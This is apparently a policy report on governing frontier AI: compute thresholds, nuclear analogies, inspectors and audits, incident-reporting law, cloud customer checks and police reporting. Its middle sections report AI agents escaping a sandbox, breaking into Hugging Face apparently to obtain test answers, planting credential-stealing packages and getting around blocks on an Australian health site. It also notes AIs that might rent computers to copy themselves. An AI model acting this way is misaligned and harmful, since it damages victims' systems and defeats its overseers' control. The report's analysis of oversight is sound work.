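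Plutonium is different because physics sets the minimum amount needed for a bomb. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and the US government says that 4 kilograms could be enough. After eight decades of weapon design, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms looks high but is not obsolete.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which risk the regulator is worried about. A regulator worried that the most advanced models will do something nobody expects should raise it, because the compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months, and a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models too. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a virus, should lower the threshold each year as training a model with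 that ability takes less compute. This would eventually subject university laboratories and small companies to rules meant for a few very large companies. No single threshold can serve both purposes, so a regulator also needs to test what models can do.

Developers can also get around a threshold. They could train a large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. They could also improve a published model with further training, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, or let a finished model spend more time on each question. Splitting a run among several cloud companies is a form of structuring, which is easier to catch with customer checks. Training over the ordinary internet, without a large data centre, has worked for models with up to 10 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether this method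 can keep up with the leading models.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years after the discovery of fission, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules for power plants. Few recommend simply copying the IAEA. Their objections include that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that private companies do most AI development, and that AI develops faster than an international body can respond.

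In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one work Hatz reviews, rivals will also consider an AI treaty unfair if it locks in one country's advantage, which is a serious problem for any plan based on American control of chips. According to another, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so AI companies shouldn't postpone safety research in the belief that they can keep their methods secret until the last moment.

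Hatz mainly finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies terms for describing a rivalry, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. This fairly answers people who reject the analogy merely by listing differences, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. But Hatz looked only for works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is a waste of time were less likely to write one, so we can't tell from the review how many experts find it helpful.

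### Is a chip like plutonium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. And AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as fissile material, because smugglers move chips, China is learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

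The argument about general use is the strongest of these. A rule that slows the supply of chips could affect every hospital, bank and university that uses AI, while one that slows the supply of plutonium inconveniences only a few reactor operators. A threshold limits the damage by exempting small users, but this works only while dangerous training runs remain far larger than ordinary ones.

The argument about inputs is weaker, because it depends on fissile material being a scarce natural resource. Natural uranium is common but the industrial plants that enrich it are scarce, although Pakistan and Iran both managed to build one. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because chips and centrifuges are both machines whose output depends on how many there are and how long they run. The comparison isn't reassuring, because the IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, even though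 it had far stronger legal rights to inspect Iran's declared nuclear plants than anybody has to inspect a data centre.

The outputs also differ. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, which summarises a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that officials can track bomb material but people can copy AI models. Counting chips can help prevent somebody from making a dangerous model, but it does little once the model has leaked or its developer has published the weights.

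The nuclear specialists Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda also think that admirers of nuclear controls exaggerate their success. In Minval Politika's translation of their *Foreign Affairs* essay, they recall that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and that Sweden and Switzerland did so largely because of the cost. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Politicians also acted after seeing Hiroshima, and AI has not caused a comparable disaster. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore lack much of what made the original work, including two superpowers that wanted it to succeed.

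Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments should control AI like nuclear technology now. He points out that the head of the AI company Anthropic has compared the most powerful systems to weaponizable nuclear material, yet such companies remain almost entirely unregulated. He is right that this is odd. But the United States lets private companies own nuclear reactors and fuel under a licence, so his comparison supports licensing AI companies more clearly than it supports taking AI away from them.

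### The price of certainty

Even a good counting system may fail because of what it reveals. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year. The Soviets, who feared espionage, offered three. The two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

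Daley used this story in War on the Rocks in August 2026 to argue that the same problem is worse when verifying AI agreements. He imagines that the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a certain size. One cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, spies and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

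AI makes this worse because it can extract secrets from data that look harmless. A rival may learn from a series of reports on chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments, and can store the reports and analyse them again with better software in five years. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can verify that only the agreed information leaves the building. He considers this approach unproven against a hostile state.

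The chemical inspectors' analyser and SecureDNA's encrypted screening already do something similar on a small scale. A chip counter that reported one total would reveal even less, but daily totals would still expose the pattern of a laboratory's work. A total every three months would hide most of that pattern, but it could arrive after a 90-day training run had finished, and 100,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days. One compromise would be for the counter to send an alert as soon as a cluster passes an agreed total, and to report nothing else.

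Daley's imagined agreement also depends on both sides preferring a warning to a surprise. If either side believes that a short lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, it will prefer secrecy, and no instrument can change that preference.

Panda and James McKeon likewise expect the main obstacles to be political. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) criticises people who write about AI for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether a state's civilian programme is really civilian. Arms-control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. A registry of commercial data centres would be the IAEA's kind of work, while a limit on American and Chinese military AI would be arms control, and inspectors trained for one would not automatically be welcome in the other.

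They also advise doing the technical work before politicians are ready for it. A Cold War treaty shows how this can help. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify the treaty, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and both governments ratified the treaty in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly measure a harmless training run together to find out how far their figures differ.

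History still gives little reason to expect great powers to accept a cap on AI. In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find that great powers have not restrained powerful weapons for which they had no substitute. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear ones. It accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal but never came close to giving it up. If advanced AI turns out to be as useful as its developers expect, it won't have a substitute either. Hatz reports that the three scholars propose allowing a few states to have advanced AI, with agreed limits on its use and a share of the benefits for everyone else. This is more realistic than a ban, but the states left out would have the same complaint Iran has about the nuclear treaty.

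Declarations restrict a great power less than a cap does, because the country can keep building. Countries can also start making them without a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the more urgent task. The IAEA starts from each government's records of its own nuclear plants, and the United States has no such records of its AI chips.

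## Supervising AI developers

Counting chips can show how much computing power an AI company has, but not what its models do. This became a practical problem in 2026, when several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.

The best-known case began when OpenAI researchers tested how well two models could hack. They turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged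 cybersecurity failures* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents had flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, another agent entered an Australian government health website. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

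California's attorney general filed the complaint in November. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims. If the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents.

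In September several industry leaders endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A promise to slow down or pause is hard to rely on if nobody outside the company can check it.

### Four levels of supervision

A government can supervise a developer at four levels, each of which gives outsiders more access than the last.

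1. **Published safety plans.** The company explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds one. The state can punish it for breaking the plan, but the company wrote the plan.
2. **Incident reports.** The company must tell the state when something goes wrong. This works only if the company notices the event and the event fits the legal definition.
3. **Independent audits.** Outsiders test the models, or check whether the company followed its plan. They usually come at intervals, and often depend on the company for their next contract.
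4. **Inspectors on site.** Officials follow one company continuously, and can ask for records and question staff without waiting for an incident.

Only two American industries, nuclear power and banking, have much experience with the last of these.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The programme began in 1978 and grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The operator must give the inspectors a rent-free office and the same immediate access that its regular employees have. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can walk through the control room, watch repairs, read the plant's own list of faults and ask workers what worries them.

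Bank examiners work mostly with documents. A federal examiner can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports, meet managers regularly and ask how they decided that a risk was acceptable. They mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks competently, and study the underlying data when they doubt the managers' answers.

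Inspectors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, a problem known as regulatory capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the agency suspected cracks in the plant's reactor and drafted an order to shut it down, but then let it run until February. Workers soon discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the cost to the owner.

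Supervisors can also see a danger and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly.

Regulators have some defences against capture. A resident nuclear inspector can stay at one plant for at most seven years. A senior bank examiner must generally wait a year before joining a bank she examined. Agencies also examine the same question at several companies at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot.

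This kind of supervision is expensive, but few companies build the most capable models. Twenty inspectors at each of six developers would make 120 people, fewer than the Federal Reserve had at eight banks. Most of the evidence is digital, so some inspectors could work remotely. They would still need to examine a model's weights on site, because copies shouldn't leave the building.

### Embedded evaluators

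Amodei also proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An Australian parliamentary committee wants to make such access part of regulation. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee has in mind "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

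The evaluator has access similar to a resident nuclear inspector's but may have less authority. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it or keep the evaluator out of an awkward meeting, and the evaluator can't order the company to change anything. A nuclear operator that shut out an inspector would be breaking federal rules and could lose its licence.

Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and describes the remedies that an expert panel proposed to Governor Gavin Newsom in November. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any who lost their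 independence. It might also assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of the pressure because a company could no longer replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how continuous access might help. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. An evaluator who talked to those researchers every week might have learned this before July and asked management why, while an annual auditor comparing the company's conduct with its published plan could easily have missed it.

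### The rules in December 2026

No American law yet puts inspectors inside AI companies. Most of the rules require safety plans and incident reports, and audits are only beginning.

| Rule | What it requires or proposes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published plans, incident reports | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
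| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus yearly independent audits | Enacted, audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports, evaluation by the Commission | In force, Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| Australian AI Standards | Published plans, rapid incident reports, independent evaluation | Proposed, bill expected in early 2027 |
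| California's November report | State standards, continuous independent testing, emergency shutdown | Proposed |

Under SB 53, a developer must also publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments before releasing each new frontier model, as Brookings explains. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut models down, but none has become law. The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, has no legal force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

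The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine a company just for refusing to supply information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with yearly revenue of 40 billion dollars could be fined up to 1.2 billion dollars. California can fine a developer at most 1 million dollars for each violation of SB 53.

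California has begun to build a market for AI auditors. In September, Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The November report goes much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

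Two think tanks have assessed the state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also supports California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It therefore argues that companies should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Carnegie wants California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

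The two assessments agree about the first step, and events in 2026 support both. If OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents, disclosure without checks leaves out too much, as Carnegie fears. But California's lawmakers defined an incident in detail in 2025, and within a year AI agents were behaving in ways the definition barely covers, which is the problem AEI describes.

### One breach under seven sets of rules

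On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around repeated blocks, read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

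Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach went unrecorded for up to 55 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, and did so on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips, which officials checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

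California's SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report of the Medicare breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the attack on Hugging Face meets all these conditions. The Medicare breach is a weaker case, because the known blocks were on the Australian website and the agent took little of value.

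EU law is less clear about what developers must report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, and the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that these should include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU but didn't report the Ruby incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

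The deadlines below assume that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August and that each rule had applied at the time.

| Rule | Would it cover the breach? | When a report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Never; 27 August if covered (15 days) |
| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | Never; 15 August if covered (72 hours) |
| SB 315 | Almost certainly not, same definition | Never |
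| EU AI Act | Uncertain | 17 August under the code of practice OpenAI signed (5 days) |
| White House accord | Creates no legal duty | Never |
| Australian AI Standards | Yes, as announced | "Rapidly", with no deadline set yet |
| California's November report | Probably | 14 August (48 hours) |

Even if a law had covered the breach, Australia might not have received a report. California's law sends reports to the state's own emergency office, and Europe's sends them to Brussels. An incident law should also require the developer to warn the victim, whose system may still be vulnerable. Australia's proposed rules would require notice to its government, and Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that they would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

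The deadlines also all start only when the company learns of an incident. A shorter deadline would have done nothing about the first eight weeks, and could reward a company for not looking. LawAI therefore wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also wants to replace the current definition of an incident with one based on observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt.

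A broader definition could produce too many reports. If software flagged one in a million agent runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 cases. A company afraid of fines might report them all, as banks over-report their customers for the same reason. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. Companies should still have to report immediately when an agent has entered somebody else's computer.

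### Should a company's own report be used to fine it?

The Australian committee proposes what it calls limited-use protection. If the law requires a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise the company. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found.

Companies might report more incidents if the state did not use their reports to fine them. Suppose a company is fined 10 million dollars if it reports an incident, and 50 million if it hides the incident and the state finds out, which happens one time in ten. Hiding the incident then costs 5 million dollars on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. The state could raise the fine for hiding incidents above 100 million dollars or get better at finding them. Reporting would also become cheaper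 than hiding if the state stopped using reports to impose fines.

In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and not a crime. In California, the attorney general is using what OpenAI told his investigators as evidence against the company. He may be right to do so, but it may make other companies less willing to share information. The EU takes a middle position: a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

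Limited-use protection would be a mistake if a company could make any evidence unusable by reporting it first. The committee's version avoids this by still allowing independent investigation, though a regulator might struggle to prove that it would have found the evidence without the report. The protection also shouldn't prevent victims from suing.

Australia's government left the idea out of the plans it announced on 10 November, though it accepted a separate recommendation to explore ways of protecting those who report (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own AI model (Mayger, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026). Managers who fear prosecution will be even more reluctant to report, so a new crime would increase the need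 for some form of protection.

### Secrets, small firms and scarce experts

AI companies fear that supervisors will leak their methods. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. Bank examiners have handled confidential papers for generations, and AI inspectors could often work under managed access, as chemical inspectors do. Model weights carry a more specific risk, because each additional person with access to them is another target for spies. Inspectors would need to be vetted at least as strictly as the company's own staff.

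Secrecy also has drawbacks. LawAI notes that California may share incident reports with parts of government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets only a yearly summary, which makes it hard to tell whether officials are too lenient. The state could publish the technical lesson of each incident once the company has fixed the flaw, leaving out anything that would help a competitor.

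Before SB 53 passed, critics often objected that it would burden smaller firms. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), a software trade association called the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome". Few small firms have to comply with the law now, but more would if the state lowered the compute threshold to keep up with more efficient training. LawAI suggests instead requiring frontier developers to report on all their models, including small ones, while exempting start-ups.

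It may be harder to find inspectors who understand what they are inspecting. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Job moves among contributors to Carnegie's report show how small the pool is. By the time the report appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Tino Cuéllar, who went to Anthropic, then welcomed California's November proposals on the company's behalf. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly, but a strict ban on such moves might leave the state with hardly anyone to hire.

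Inspectors can be useful without knowing as much as the company's researchers, provided they can demand explanations. California's current law doesn't give them that power. An incident report has to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and LawAI points out that the emergency office can't require a technical investigation. More detailed reports and the power to question staff would help even a small office.

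### Pressure over what models say

An official who can delay a model's release can also hint to its developer that the model's answers about politics are a problem. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) shows how this could happen. The NRA alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. According to KPMG's comparison of state AI laws, the same department will receive incident reports under New York's RAISE Act.

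The federal government already uses its purchasing power to influence AI models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can avoid that standard by not selling to the government, but they can't opt out of inspections that way.

The best way to keep supervisors from judging a model's opinions is to give them a narrow task. The California panel considered only catastrophic risk. Inspectors who check whether a model can help make bioweapons, or whether agents can escape control, have little reason to look at what a model says about the governor. But CalMatters reports that members of the panel expect a system of licensed auditors to make it easier to test for other harms later. Each added subject, such as discrimination or mental health, would give officials more reason to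 judge ordinary answers.

The proposed shutdown power needs the tightest limits. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. An unjustified order could therefore keep a model offline until a court acted, and in the last week of an election campaign that might be long enough to affect the vote. The legislature could guard against this by making an order expire after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

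## Checking AI customers and reporting users to the police

A government could make AI companies watch their customers, as banks must, in addition to having inspectors inside the companies watch their models and staff. The rules could cover firms that rent enormous amounts of computing power, people who want a model's riskiest abilities (such as advanced hacking), and everybody who talks to a chatbot. Each group would lose more privacy than the one before. Checking firms that rent computing power mostly means looking at a few companies' bills, while checking chatbot users means reading what hundreds of millions of people write in private.

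### Firms that rent computing power

US export rules keep Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but in 2023 nothing stopped them from renting the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to close this gap by making cloud companies, which rent out computing power, check their largest customers:

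1. The government sets a threshold in total arithmetic operations and revises it as training becomes more efficient. Cloud companies already record chip-hours in order to bill customers, and can convert them into operations.
2. The cloud company establishes who each customer above the threshold is, looks for signs of fraud and keeps records.
3. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile that the government supplies.
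4. The government can order it to turn a customer away.

Egan and Heim prefer this to banning Chinese customers, because they expect American cloud companies would lose business under a ban while China built up its own industry. Renting out chips also leaves more control than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Unlike banks, cloud companies may also have to watch for an AI that rents computers to copy itself, which Egan and Heim mention in a footnote. Confirming that a real legal entity is behind every large account would make this harder.

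A cloud company would find it hard to overlook a customer training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On H100 chips, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly 140 million dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. The customer could split the work among 20 cloud companies so that each saw only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but each company would still bill about 7 million dollars. The 20 data centres would also have to exchange data constantly, which slows training.

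Someone also has to add up the computing power that a customer buys from different cloud companies. Egan and Heim want these companies to cooperate with each other and with the government. They also ask for guidance on antitrust law, which could otherwise deter competitors from sharing information about their customers. The total is useful only if officials can tell that 20 customers have the same owner, but since March 2025 American companies have not had to tell the Treasury who owns them.

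Egan and Heim argue that the scheme needs no sacrifice of privacy, because cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses. But the government would learn it too, which is some loss of privacy. The loss is small, because the record contains a firm's name and a quantity, not its data or its model. A more serious weakness is that the largest developers own their data centres or have a close partner that does. Egan and Heim leave the details of this problem to later research, but suggest that such firms might keep the same records about themselves.

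In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers by name, address, means of payment and IP address, and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Because the rule exempted Americans, companies would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out which were foreign. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on an earlier order that he had signed in 2021, but by late 2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

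### People who want advanced hacking tools

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who want to exploit them. Refusing all requests to find flaws would leave defenders without help, so AI companies have begun to distinguish between users.

In 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models to have a person show government identification. Each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added a programme for security work, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team. In April Anthropic went further and restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations that build or protect important software.

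An identity check is useful mainly because it forces an attacker to give their own name or steal someone else's. It doesn't reveal what a customer intends, and it wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents in which companies' own AI agents broke into other people's computers, because no customer was involved.

These checks exclude some defenders. A researcher can't get access if the company doesn't accept her country's documents, or if she works under a pseudonym because a government or a criminal gang is looking for her. A small hospital has as much to fear from hackers as a large bank, but nobody will put it on a list of fifty. Amateur biologists who order DNA have a similar problem, and suppliers sometimes let them provide references instead. AI companies could also accept references, and could let people appeal refusals.

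For most users, the loss of privacy is modest, because they are asking for a special tool and know beforehand that the company will check them. LawAI argues that government-mandated monitoring may be justified for AI if it concentrates on the most serious threats. Checking people who request hacking tools fits that description fairly well, and much better than reading everyone's conversations.

### The account that OpenAI closed

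In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence, and employees reviewed it. According to plaintiffs cited in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), two of the employees believed that she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police.

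OpenAI's standard for reporting a user to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). The company concluded that the account did not meet this standard.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people, six of them at the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. Five of the dead were pupils. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. Bruno (2026) recounts in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that the company also found a second account she had opened and passed it on to the police. OpenAI has since told federal ministers that under its revised protocol it would refer the original account to the police.

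A referral might not have prevented the attack. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and about guns in her home, according to *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake*, an article in Unpublished by Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University. He takes this as evidence that a company seeing only a user's chats lacks the context to judge a threat. It is also an argument for reporting, because nobody could combine what police knew with the conversations OpenAI had not shared.

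### Canada's response

Politicians reacted within two weeks. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and came away disappointed, and the justice minister threatened to legislate. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold above which AI companies would have to report people who plot violence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told The Canadian Press (2026) that a reporting rule should be considered, but that it was "really hard to write this appropriately" without side effects.

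Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would apply to public chatbots that can imitate human relationships, according to *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026). The makers of these chatbots would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have a protocol for users in crisis, including those who talk of violence. In some cases the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help.

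The bill does not require anyone to call the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected that it lacked the reporting threshold her province had asked for. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, replied that a duty to inform the authorities was "a different step" and that OpenAI had a protocol but made "an egregious human error" (Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) quotes both). His explanation doesn't match OpenAI's. The remedy is training and supervision if the employees misapplied the standard, but if they applied it correctly, the standard was wrong and only a different one would have led to a call.

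In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Four days later, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. The request followed a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* of alleged conversations in which ChatGPT discussed a classroom shooting with Van Rootselaar. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) quotes Diab, who also thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough for prosecutors.

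Investigators have had trouble finding out what happened. The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its practices and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The company didn't comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the material. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. In California, the company wants a federal judge to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages sealed and to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

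Canadian officials fault OpenAI both for telling the police too little and for gathering too much information about people. In May, four Canadian privacy commissioners found that it had broken privacy law by collecting vast amounts of personal information to train its models, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

By early December Bill C-34 was still before a parliamentary committee. Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the committee that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by a commission that doesn't exist yet (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The new regulator would take about 18 months to set up (Global News'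 *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*), so chatbot companies may not know before 2028 what a crisis protocol must contain.

### A million false alarms a week

Any search of everyone's chats for people planning a mass killing would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in ten million is planning an attack.

1. There are 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 planners.
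2. Software that detects 90 percent of them flags 108.
3. If it also flags 0.1 percent of everybody else, it flags about 1.2 million innocent people.

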